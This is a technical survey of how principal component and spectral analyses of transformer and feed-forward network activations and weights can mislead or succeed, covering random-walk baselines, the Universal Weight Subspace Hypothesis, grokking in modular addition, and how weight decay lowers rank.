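Song and Zhong's method in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates the effect of a token's position from the effect of the text around it. For the token at position t in text c, they write its vector as

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

1. **The overall mean, μ,** is the average over all texts and positions.
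2. **The position part, pos(t),** is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ.
3. **The context part, ctx(c),** is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ.
4. **The remainder, resid(c,t),** is whatever the first three parts leave unexplained, including most of what is specific to the word.

In models including GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position parts form a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral. The context parts form clusters that match the texts' topics, and they are nearly perpendicular to the position parts. The leading subspace can therefore contain directions for both position and topic, but only the topic directions reflect content.

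The spiral can arise simply because neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Principal components of smoothly changing data tend to be waves, which trace loops or spirals when plotted against each other. A simple test of a gap is to subtract pos(t) from every vector and recompute the spectrum. If the gap disappears, it came from position.

### Low-rank activations from full-rank weights

Low-dimensional activations are not evidence of low-rank weights. If the inputs to a layer have covariance Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives outputs with covariance WΣWᵀ, whose rank can't exceed that of Σ. Inputs confined to 50 directions therefore produce outputs confined to at most 50, even when W has full rank. W could stay at full rank indefinitely, because plain gradient descent would never change how the randomly initialized W acts on the unused input directions.

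The weights can also make the outputs more concentrated than the inputs. Wang and colleagues factored the variance of attention outputs along each direction into how much the heads' combined outputs vary and how strongly the attention-output matrix stretches that variation. They concluded that the matrix causes much of the drop in effective rank.

Even a random matrix can lower the effective rank. If inputs that vary equally in every direction pass through a large random square matrix, the outputs have an effective rank of about 80% by Wang and colleagues' measure, because some of the matrix's singular values are close to zero. Staats and colleagues found that trained attention-output matrices have nearly random spectra, so part of the difference between 60% and 100% may not reflect anything the model has learned.

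### Curved surfaces

Principal components measure how many dimensions a flat space needs to contain the data. The intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a single angle t determines 100 coordinates:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

If t is spread evenly around the circle, every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated. All 100 covariance eigenvalues are equal, so there is no gap and the participation ratio is 100. Yet the data form a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, so a flat spectrum doesn't rule out low-dimensional structure.

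*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both linear and intrinsic dimension in Pythia models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It defined the linear dimension as the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance. It estimated the intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first about half the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about one time in a thousand, because volume grows much faster with distance.

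The linear dimension was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to the models' width, while the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten across very different widths. The same contrast appeared on ordinary text and on artificial sentences with up to 12 independent word choices. In trained models, the intrinsic dimension reflected meaningful combinations of words, while the linear dimension reflected superficial variety in the wording.

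The figure of ten is approximate. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* shows that noise can make the neighbour-distance method substantially overestimate the intrinsic dimension. A small intrinsic dimension also doesn't give a short list of directions to interpret, because the relevant directions on a curved surface change from place to place.

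## Principal components of training runs and of collections of models

Researchers also use the weights themselves as data for principal component analysis. Snapshots of one network during training can show whether its weights move within a low-dimensional subspace, and a collection of finished models can show whether training on different tasks leads to the same directions in weight space. In both cases, the eigenvalues often fall steeply. This is unsurprising, because successive snapshots are nearly the same and many publicly available models started from the same weights.

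### A random walk looks low-dimensional

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the analysis gives when there is nothing to find. Their null model is a random walk of n steps,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where the steps ξₜ are independent and have mean zero, and there are far more dimensions than steps. Independent steps in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so each one goes in a new direction and no small subspace contains the walk. Yet after centring, the kth principal component holds a share of the variance equal to

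6 / (π²k²)

The first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the first six together hold 91%. The participation ratio is 2.5 however long the walk is. The spectrum even has a gap, since the first eigenvalue is four times the second.

The derivation has three steps:

1. **Compare positions.** Give every step length 1. The positions after s and t steps have their first min(s, t) steps in common, and their other steps are perpendicular, so their inner product is about min(s, t). After centring, the n × n table of these products has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant.
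2. **Find the eigenvectors.** Apart from effects at the ends, the inverse of this table turns a sequence x into 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₊₁. Applied to the wave cos(πkt/n), this returns the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), which is about (πk/n)² when k is much smaller than n.
3. **Invert.** The eigenvalues of the original table are therefore about n²/(π²k²). They add up to n²/6, and dividing by this total gives the formula.

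Slow waves are the largest in a random walk because the walk sums its steps. A slow variation in those steps accumulates for a long time before it reverses, while a fast one soon cancels out.

The position along component k follows the wave cos(πkt/n), so plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. In a plot of a training run, a reader could easily mistake this smooth arc for a turn from one phase of learning to another. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves almost exactly. The result also holds when steps are larger in some directions than in others, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

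### Comparison with real training

Training also has a pull towards lower loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model it by shrinking the position slightly before each step:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

For roughly the first 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, this behaves like a free random walk. After that, the pull balances the noise, the position wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum, and the largest eigenvalues become closer in size.

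If the pull is stronger in some directions than in others, the weights move furthest in the directions where it is weakest. The leading components are then the directions in which the loss changes least, whereas someone looking for important directions wants those in which it changes most.

The researchers compared these predictions with two real training runs. In one, they trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps and recorded the weights at each of the first, middle and last 1,500 steps. The spectra generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, particularly at the end. A steady drift would explain this, because the first component of a long walk with drift points along the drift. In the other run, they trained a linear image classifier. Its spectrum was steeper than a random walk's at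 first, but by the middle of training it had flattened apart from the first component, as the model with a pull predicts.

A steep spectrum of snapshots is therefore weak evidence that training happens in a small subspace. The spectrum should be compared with that of a high-dimensional random walk, whose kth component explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. In ResNet-50-v2, only one direction clearly exceeded this baseline. Researchers can also decompose the steps instead of the positions, as some studies of grokking do with weight updates, because the steps of a random walk have a nearly flat spectrum.

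### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists have found a similar problem in recordings of brain activity. In 2023 Shinn showed that principal component analysis produces oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation, when the signals are smooth or the same signal occurs at shifted times. Suppose each recording contains one bump of activity at a random moment. Apart from effects at the ends of the recording, the covariance between two moments then depends only on the time between them, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. These waves describe how the bumps are spread over time.

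Commenting on this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different data can have the same principal components. They illustrate this with a plain cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They also warn that more specialised methods may not avoid the problem. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotating patterns in brain activity, has found them where none exist.

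So smooth curves in a plot of a training run's leading components aren't evidence of cycles or phases in learning. Evidence of those would have to come from something other than the components, such as the network's performance on a particular skill.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

Finished models have no order in time, so the random-walk result doesn't apply to them. But they may share a starting point, which matters for the most ambitious claim of this kind, made in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (December 2025; third version October 2026). The paper covers more than 1,200 models and concludes that networks with the same architecture converge on a few shared directions in each layer, whatever their task, data or initial weights.

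In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Take the same layer's weight matrix from every model and stack the rows of all these matrices in one table.
2. Subtract the average row.
3. Compute the principal components and keep the leading ones, either a fixed number or enough to reach a chosen share of the variance.
4. Rebuild each model by projecting its rows onto those directions and adding the average row back.

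The data points are rows of weight matrices, and each model supplies hundreds or thousands per layer. The researchers usually exclude the first and last layers, which differ between tasks. In the strongest tests, they rebuild a model that they did not use to compute the principal directions.

| Collection | Starting point | Result for left-out models, original → rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 vision transformers | Fine-tuned from a pretrained model | Accuracy 91.3% → 87.8% |
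| 50 Llama-3-8B models | Fine-tuned | Spectrum only |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Described as fine-tuned | Spectrum only |
| 8 Flan-T5 models | Fine-tuned | Spectrum and storage only |
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | Trained on one base model | Text-overlap score 73.7 → 72.3 |
| 9 ResNet-50 classifiers | From scratch | Accuracy 81.0% → 77.9% |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly from scratch | Inception Score 3.208 → 3.204 |
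| 20 generators of 3D shapes | From scratch | No left-out test |

The introduction describes the vision transformers and Llama models as having different initialisations, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned.

### How low-dimensional the spectra are

The small eigenvalues reported for the Llama models are weaker evidence of low-dimensional structure than they appear. The researchers report that most eigenvalues are below 0.001 and conclude that most directions contribute almost nothing. Their plots show each eigenvalue as a share of the total variance. With 4,096 directions, the average share is 0.00024, so every eigenvalue would be below 0.001 even if the variance were spread equally across them. The researchers also suggest discarding any component that holds less than 1% of the variance, which in that case would discard every component.

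The storage figures give a better idea of the dimension. For the Flan-T5 models, keeping 90% of the variance saved 85% of the storage. For matrices with 768 rows and columns, this implies at least 100 shared directions, which is well below 768 but more than a handful. Storing one copy of the base model instead of all eight models would have saved 87.5%.

The paper also includes a theorem that addresses a narrower question than its title suggests. The theorem assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution and that their ideal solutions have a leading subspace with an eigenvalue gap after it. It then uses the Davis-Kahan bound to show how accurately one can estimate that subspace from T trained models. Part of the error falls as 1/√T, and the rest depends on how well each model learned its task. The researchers state that the theorem "concerns estimation only" and doesn't imply that a low-rank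 shared subspace exists.

A second theorem in the appendix gives conditions under which two networks trained on the same kind of data end up with similar leading subspaces. But the theorem assumes that training aligns each layer's weights with the leading directions of that layer's inputs, which is most of what we would want to prove.

### Models fine-tuned from one base

Suppose that all the models in a collection started from the same base weights W₀. The weights of model m are then

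Wₘ = W₀ + Δₘ

where Δₘ is the change from fine-tuning, usually small compared with W₀. Whether W₀ stays in the data depends on what one subtracts:

- **Centring across models** subtracts the average matrix, W₀ + Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change. This leaves Δₘ − Δ̄, and W₀ cancels exactly.
- **Centring by feature** subtracts one average row from every row of every matrix. This leaves nearly all of W₀ in each model.

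The method uses the second kind. In a 768 × 768 matrix of independent entries with mean zero, the average row holds only about 1/768 of the energy, or 0.13%. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by 5% of its size, the change has 0.25% as much energy as W₀. More than 99% of the energy that the analysis decomposes therefore comes from the base model. Pooling 500 such models adds up 500 nearly identical copies of the same spectrum, which multiplies every eigenvalue by about 500 and barely changes its share of the variance.

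The pooled scree plot would therefore look almost the same as the base model's, even if the 500 tasks had nothing in common. The "universal" subspace of a fine-tuned collection may largely be the leading subspace of W₀. The researchers acknowledge that centring across models would remove the base, and that their algorithm centres by feature instead. They still count these collections as evidence of convergence.

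Their baseline doesn't address the problem. It shows what the spectrum would look like if each model had learned its own separate directions, which nobody would expect of models that started from the same weights. A better baseline would be to add random changes of the right size to W₀ and repeat the analysis. One could also subtract W₀ from each model and check whether the remaining differences have a concentrated spectrum.

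The number of models also overstates the variety in some collections. More than 100 of the 177 GPT-2 models belong to one series from a single user, and their names differ mainly by software project. If these are close variants, they add much less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

The reconstruction tests show that the directions are useful but do not show where they came from. Rebuilding the vision transformers with 16 directions per layer lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1% for models that had helped determine the directions, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for others. If the method works as described, every rebuilt matrix has a rank of at most 17, from the 16 directions and the average row. It would be remarkable for a vision transformer to stay this accurate at such a low rank, because milder cuts badly damaged the language models in the ablation experiments described earlier.

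Even so, this would mainly show that each model's weights are close to low rank. To show that the tasks share something beyond the base, the 16 directions would have to do better than the 16 leading directions of W₀ alone. Another useful baseline would be W₀ paired with each model's own final layer, because a good base model may already perform well on many of the tasks.

### Adapters

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the 500 Mistral adapters. They were trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps W₀ fixed and learns a small addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices. The analysis covers only A and B, so W₀ isn't in the data.

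The researchers computed shared directions from different numbers of adapters and used them to rebuild adapters for nine other tasks. When the directions came from 50 adapters, the rebuilt adapters scored 55.8 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely the output matches a reference answer. The score rose to 71.9 with 250 adapters and 72.3 with 450, while the original adapters scored 73.7. In a separate test, projecting onto the leftover directions gave much worse results. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning one model on different tasks changes it along similar directions. Mistral's score without an adapter would show how much of the 72.3 came from the base model.

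The base model may also be why the directions are similar. Each gradient update to A combines the layer's input vectors. Early in training, those inputs come from a model that has barely changed from the base, so adapters for different tasks receive inputs with much the same leading directions.

The researchers also caution that different factors A and B can give the same product BA, as with a head's value and attention-output matrices. A spectrum computed from A and B separately therefore partly reflects how training happened to divide the product between them. Decomposing BA would avoid this.

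### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 classifiers share structure that can't come from a common starting point, because they were trained from random weights. Their training data was as different as faces, medical scans and house numbers. The researchers rebuilt five of the classifiers, each time using directions computed only from the other eight. Mean accuracy was 81.0% before rebuilding. After rebuilding, it was 56.7% with enough directions to explain 60% of the variance, 77.9% with enough for 80%, and 80.9% with enough for 95%.

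But they share it within a very small space. A convolutional layer contains a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each pair of input and output channels. The researchers treated each kernel as one data point, so a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine dimensions. Of the 52 layers they analysed, 36 have 1 × 1 kernels. Each of these kernels is a single number, so projecting it onto one direction changes nothing.

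The compression within the nine dimensions is real, since the number of coefficients in a related test implies that the 80% threshold kept fewer than two directions per layer on average. Smoothness may explain some of this. If neighbouring weights in a kernel tend to be similar, the first component will be a nearly uniform grid and the next ones will be gradients across it, whatever the network has learned. Dyer and Kording mention the same effect in photographs, whose principal components are waves because nearby pixels are similar.

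The StyleGAN2 result also concerns 3 × 3 kernels, in nine of the 13 layers the generators share. Rebuilding these kernels barely changed the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety. The images changed more, with a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full range.

The 3D generators are closer to the original claim, because their layers are ordinary weight matrices. Each of the 20 learned a single shape from its own random start. The rebuilt models usually produced similar shapes, though their average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. The researchers kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variance but didn't report how many that was. If the 20 models had used unrelated directions, the same threshold would have kept more directions, and the rebuilt models could have been just as good.

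The appendix doesn't list any collection of transformers trained from scratch, although such a collection would be the hardest test of the hypothesis. The positions in a kernel mean the same thing in every image network, but the coordinates of a residual stream don't mean the same thing in separately trained transformers, so their weight matrices might have no leading directions in common. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the coordinates of their base model, so ten transformers trained from different random initializations would test the hypothesis better than 500 fine-tuned from the same base model.

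## Networks trained on tasks whose structure is known

Artificial tasks let researchers check conclusions drawn from a network's spectrum against a known answer. This isn't possible for a language model, because nobody knows how many directions it should use. Researchers write the rules that generate the data, calculate how many directions a good solution needs and what they should represent, and then train a network and examine its spectrum. They can also work out what a rival solution would look like, which matters because finding ten large eigenvalues is informative only if another plausible solution would have produced a different number.

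### Five hidden processes

The experiment in *Transformers learn factored representations* is the strongest case for reading structure from a spectrum. It uses sequences generated by five small random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination of five symbols has its own token, for a total of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer receives only these tokens, with no labels showing which symbols a token stands for or how many processes there are.

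Each process has a hidden state that affects its later symbols, so a network that predicts well must keep an estimate of all five states. The estimate for one process consists of three numbers under one constraint (in three of the processes, they are probabilities that add up to 1). It therefore varies in two dimensions. A network could store the five estimates in two ways:

- **Separately.** Each process gets its own two-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the others, for a total of 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.
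- **Jointly.** The network stores one number for every combination of states. That makes 3⁵ = 243 numbers under one constraint, or 242 dimensions.

Because the processes are independent, storing their hidden states separately or jointly allows equally good predictions, so a low loss doesn't show which method the network uses. A linear regression from the activations to the hidden states can also succeed in both cases. The spectrum does distinguish them, because 95% of the activation variance takes up 10 directions with separate storage and 135 with joint storage. In the trained network it took up 11, down from about 100 before training.

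This network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint solution. But networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for that solution, gave similar results.

To find out what the directions represented, the researchers varied one of the five processes at a time, holding the other four fixed, and ran principal component analysis on the resulting activations. This gave one subspace per process. If the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of the pooled activations. They added up to 14, and the pooled activations had 12 dimensions, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. Before training, they had overlapped heavily.

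The spectrum of the token embedding matrix also matched the theory. This matrix has to distinguish symbols, not hidden states. The three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each, and the two with four symbols need three each, so the theory predicts 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. After training, about 12 singular values were large enough to matter, and only their singular vectors sorted the tokens by the symbols of the hidden processes.

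Much of this success depends on the design of the data, which comes from a few independent processes that each contribute a similar amount of variance. If one process had contributed a hundredth as much as each of the others, it would have held about 0.25% of the total, and a 95% count would have missed it. The researchers also had two predictions that differed by more than a factor of ten, and they could vary one process at a time because they had built all five. They trained without weight decay, which rules it out as the cause of the low dimension. They did not test whether deleting the remaining directions made the network's predictions worse, so the experiment gives better evidence of where the information is than of what the network's behaviour depends on.

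In another version, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer then can't tell whether a given token is genuine, so the estimates for the five processes become linked, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They later added dimensions, and more of them when there was more noise. A low count partway through training may therefore reflect an early approximation rather than the structure of the task.

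The count also depended on the architecture. A recurrent network (an older design that reads one token at a time) with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, as the transformer did, but one with 64 dimensions used about 16 on the same data.

### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number and keeps only the remainder. When the divisor is 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Researchers train the network on some of the 97² = 9,409 possible input pairs and test it on the rest.

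In 2022, Power and colleagues described a surprising result of such training and named it grokking. The network soon answers all the training questions correctly but does badly on questions held out for testing, because it has memorised the answers. After many more passes through the same training questions, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers with strong weight decay, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 had memorised the training questions within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, the point Mehendale and Chopra call the onset.

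Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a transformer computes after it groks. It represents each number a as a point on a circle,

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/97

and k is a whole number, the frequency. The addition formulas of trigonometry then turn products of the coordinates of a and b into cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

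One circle would be enough in principle, but with k = 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. Other frequencies arrange the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Adding the scores from several circles clearly separates the correct answer from the wrong ones.

This solution has a distinctive spectrum. Suppose that the embedding of a is

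Σ rₖ (cos(wₖa) uₖ + sin(wₖa) vₖ)

where the sum runs over the frequencies in use, rₖ is the radius of each circle, and all the vectors uₖ and vₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Over the 97 numbers, the squares of each cosine wave add up to 97/2, and so do the squares of each sine wave. The products of any two different waves add up to zero. The singular values are therefore rₖ√(97/2), and each appears twice. A network with m frequencies has 2m nonzero singular values in equal pairs, so four frequencies give eight directions and then a gap.

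Two equal singular values determine a plane but not the axes within it, as with any tied eigenvalues. Here, rotating the axes only changes where the circle starts, so cos(wa − φ) and sin(wa − φ) describe it equally well for every angle φ. If two circles have the same radius, four singular values tie, and a singular vector can mix the two frequencies. A Fourier transform would still separate them, but a researcher would think to use one only if they already expected waves.

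A circle in a plot of principal components isn't strong evidence by itself, because principal components of smooth data tend to be waves anyway. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a better test on a network that learned modular addition. The test feeds points from all over the plane of the first two components into the network and records the answers. The plane divides into pie slices, with one answer per slice. The network averages the embeddings of the two numbers and gives the answer for the slice where the midpoint falls. The test shows how the network uses the plane, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

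The rule of two directions per frequency needs adjusting for other designs. Mehendale and Chopra point out that a feed-forward network that receives a and b through separate inputs needs four. The number of directions also depends on the shape of the waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that feed-forward networks with the ReLU function learn input weights closer to square waves than to smooth ones. A square wave is a sum of smooth waves at 1, 3, 5 and so on times its base frequency, with amplitudes in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. If many units used ideal square waves with one base frequency and different starting points, the first two directions would hold only 81% of the energy. Reaching 95% would take ten directions, from which someone who expected smooth waves would wrongly infer five frequencies.

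### Counting directions by the network's outputs

Mehendale and Chopra also measured how many directions their networks needed. They took one weight matrix at a time, kept its k largest singular values, set the rest to zero and left the other matrices unchanged. They then found the smallest k that met each of two standards:

- **The accuracy count** is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy.
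- **The output count** is the smallest k that changes the network's outputs by at most 10%. If f holds the original outputs for all the test questions and fₖ holds the outputs after the cut, this means ‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1‖f‖.

The accuracy count can fall even if the network still uses the same number of directions. A network's answer is the output with the highest score, and its margin is the correct output's score minus the highest wrong score. As the margin grows, removing directions can distort the outputs more before any answer changes.

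This happened in a feed-forward network with 128 hidden units. It began at about step 12,600. The table gives average counts, out of 128, for the network's first layer.

| State of the network | Accuracy count | Output count |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 116 |
| Before the onset, step 11,000 | 119 | 122 |
| Step 20,000 | 65 | 122 |
| End of training, step 100,000 | 89 | 127 |
| Trained on random labels | – | 123 |

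The output count did not fall after the network grokked, and it ended above the counts for untrained networks and for networks trained on random labels. Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to use half as many directions after grokking, but this is because the typical margin grew more than fourfold between step 12,500 and step 20,000.

The high output count is correct for this network, because it was trained to output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. That target contains all 48 frequencies in equal strength. If a network matched the target, removing one frequency would change its outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is over the limit. Mehendale and Chopra also trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Cross-entropy doesn't require an exact match, and the output count was about 120 around the onset and fell to between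 70 and 81 by the end of training. The number of directions needed for a task therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.

Deleting the directions outside the leading subspace hardly affected the answers, but adding random noise to them reduced the feed-forward network's accuracy more than adding the same noise within the subspace. With the subspace size set by the accuracy count, accuracy was 71% with noise outside the subspace and 92% with noise within it.

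### The transformer's narrowing

In the transformers, both counts fell. Mehendale and Chopra examined the embedding, the unembedding and the two feed-forward matrices. About 3,000 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was 16%, each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10%. This fell to 11 to 17 at the onset and 8 to 13 at the end of training. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing "subspace crystallisation". It coincided with the stage in which the network removes what it had memorised, according to a measure that Nanda and colleagues introduced.

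The final number agrees with the theory of modular addition. About four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power, which predicts eight directions, and the average accuracy count for the embedding was 7.7. Keeping the leading directions preserved over 99% of the test accuracy, whereas keeping random subspaces of the same dimension preserved at most 12.5%, which is good evidence that behaviour depends on the leading subspace. This comparison has the same weakness as other count-matched controls, because keeping only a random subspace also removes more of the matrix's energy, but the output count doesn't rely on the comparison.

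Seven transformers that memorised the training questions and never grokked serve as a null model. It took 68 to 84 directions to capture 99% of the energy in their up-projection matrices, compared with about 18 in the networks that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could account for part of the difference. The seventh had the same settings as the networks that grokked but still required between 68 and 84 directions, so neither memorising the data nor the training procedure was enough to produce the low rank.

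Even here, the weight spectrum alone would have given the wrong number of directions for some matrices. The unembedding needed 24 directions to capture 99% of its energy but at most 13 to keep the outputs within 10%. The extra directions are real parts of the matrix but contribute little to the outputs.

The low rank was more likely a result of grokking than its cause. The effective rank of the up-projection matrix, by the entropy-based measure, fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, whether the onset came early or late. Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of the embedding from the start of training by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. Limiting it to 32, 24, 16 or 8 directions stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking, although the finished solution needs only about eight. All five control networks, which used the same kind of product without a limit,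 grokked. Learning a task can evidently require more directions than the finished solution does, so a low-rank result doesn't mean that a low-rank network could have learned the task.

In these experiments, the leading 60-dimensional weight subspaces of separately trained feed-forward networks overlapped no more than random subspaces would. But when Mehendale and Chopra rotated one network's hidden activations to fit another's, the second network's output layer reached 96% accuracy on them, compared with 1% before the rotation. The networks had learned equivalent solutions in different coordinates, and pooling their weights in a single scree plot would have hidden this.

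### The number of classes in the first layer

The number of dimensions is simpler to predict for classification tasks. If the examples of each class cluster around a centre, the C centres lie in a space of at most C − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. For round clusters of equal width, the best possible classifier needs only an example's position within that space.

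Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, reports that trained networks match this prediction. He trained 1,569 feed-forward ReLU networks, most commonly 32 layers deep and 256 units wide, on tasks of this kind and on the MNIST handwritten digits. In all 240 networks that he counted as converged, the first layer had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions. The MNIST results were close to this rule.

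The random part of the weights, unrelated to the task, seemed to matter little. When Henry increased weight decay until this part had shrunk to a thousandth of its original scale, accuracy changed by less than 0.008. He also fed the trained networks random noise with the same mean and variance as the data, and their activations showed the same rank structure. This suggests that the low-dimensional structure is in the weights and doesn't merely reflect low-dimensional inputs.

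Henry is a security engineer working independently, and the accompanying paper, *Task Rank Is Imprinted in the Input Layer*, was still a draft when he wrote the post. He has published the networks, so others can check the count. He doesn't explain in the post how large a dimension must be to count as significant, and an exact result could depend on that threshold. The tasks are also easy in that flat boundaries can separate the classes, and a classical linear method would find the same C − 1 dimensions without a deep network.

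It isn't yet clear why training produces this result. One possible explanation is that the first updates to the weights are nearly low rank. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) supports this for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With GELU, the smaller singular values of the first layer's initial gradient shrank in proportion to the starting weights, but with ReLU they stayed about as large as the leading ones. Henry's networks use ReLU, so low-rank first updates don't readily explain his result.

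A network's activations don't always reflect the rank of its task, either. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) compared tasks with known ranks from 1 to 64 and recorded the lowest rank each network's activations reached. This lowest rank was almost uncorrelated with the task's rank (0.008 for stable rank and 0.004 for effective rank). The paper attributes the low ranks in early layers to the networks' depth and nonlinear functions. The result doesn't contradict Henry, who counted significant dimensions in the first layer, but it means one can't take the lowest rank found anywhere in a network as the rank of its task.

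### From artificial tasks to language

Experiments on controlled tasks show that a spectrum can give the right number of dimensions and its leading directions can match the true parts of a problem. In the successful cases, researchers knew what number to expect and had a control that would have given a different number. Mehendale and Chopra tested only modular arithmetic and left open whether language models have a comparably clean subspace.

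Nuclear physics falls between modular addition and language, because the data are real but physicists already have a good approximate theory. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix in their leading principal components. Relatively few components were enough to recover most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount. The researchers could interpret this change because it resembled the largest term in the standard formula, which grows with the total number of particles.

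Language probably has far more parts than any of these tasks. *Transformers learn factored representations* suggests that large models are under even more pressure to store parts separately, since the dimensions needed for joint storage grow exponentially with the number of parts. That is plausible, but separate storage needn't be low-dimensional. If a text depended on 5,000 independent processes like those in the experiment, storing them separately would take 10,000 dimensions, two for each process, and a typical 7-billion-parameter model has only 4,096. The model would have to omit some parts or let their directions overlap, as in superposition. The parts would also differ greatly in how often they matter, so their eigenvalues could decline gradually without a gap.

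Comparing models of different widths can test whether the number of dimensions is fixed. In the five-process experiment, the network used roughly the same number of directions when its residual stream was four times as wide, because the task determined that number. But in the Pythia language models that Lee and colleagues measured, the number grew in proportion to the width. It should have levelled off if the structure of language required only a fixed number of directions and these models were already wide enough to hold them.

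## Training with and without weight decay

Mehendale and Chopra used strong weight decay to train the transformers that settled into about eight directions. Most language models are also trained with some decay, so decay might partly explain why a spectrum is compact. Researchers can test this by training the same network several times and changing only the decay. Attention layers are well suited to this test because they multiply weight matrices together, and decay affects a product differently from a single matrix.

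### Why decay lowers the rank of a product

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose a network multiplies two weights, a and b, and only their product w = ab affects its predictions. It could produce w = 0.09 with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, for a penalty of 0.41λ, or with a = b = 0.3, for a penalty of 0.09λ. Because a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|, the smallest possible penalty for a product w is λ|w|. Penalising the squares of the factors therefore amounts to penalising the absolute value of the product.

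A penalty of λw²/2 on a single weight pulls it towards zero with a force of λw, which shrinks as the weight does. A penalty of λ|w| pulls with a constant force of λ, so a product penalized this way reaches exactly zero unless the rest of the loss pushes it away from zero with a force greater than λ.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove the same for matrices. In an attention head, the transposed key and query matrices can play the roles of A and B, so that ABᵀ is the query-key product. The attention-output and value matrices form a second product of this kind. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of ABᵀ, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, then

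s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The left side is the nuclear norm of the product. The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced, meaning AᵀA = BᵀB.

Training with decay produces this balance. Let G be the change in the product that would reduce the loss fastest. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the factors at the rates

dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

The terms with G add the same amount to AᵀA as to BᵀB, so they cancel when one subtracts one from the other. Only the decay terms remain, and the imbalance at time t is

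AᵀA − BᵀB = e^(−2λt) × (its starting value)

The imbalance therefore shrinks exponentially for any differentiable loss, and can become negligible long before training converges. From then on, weight decay on the factors acts as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the two penalties lead to the same local minima, within the maximum rank the head allows.

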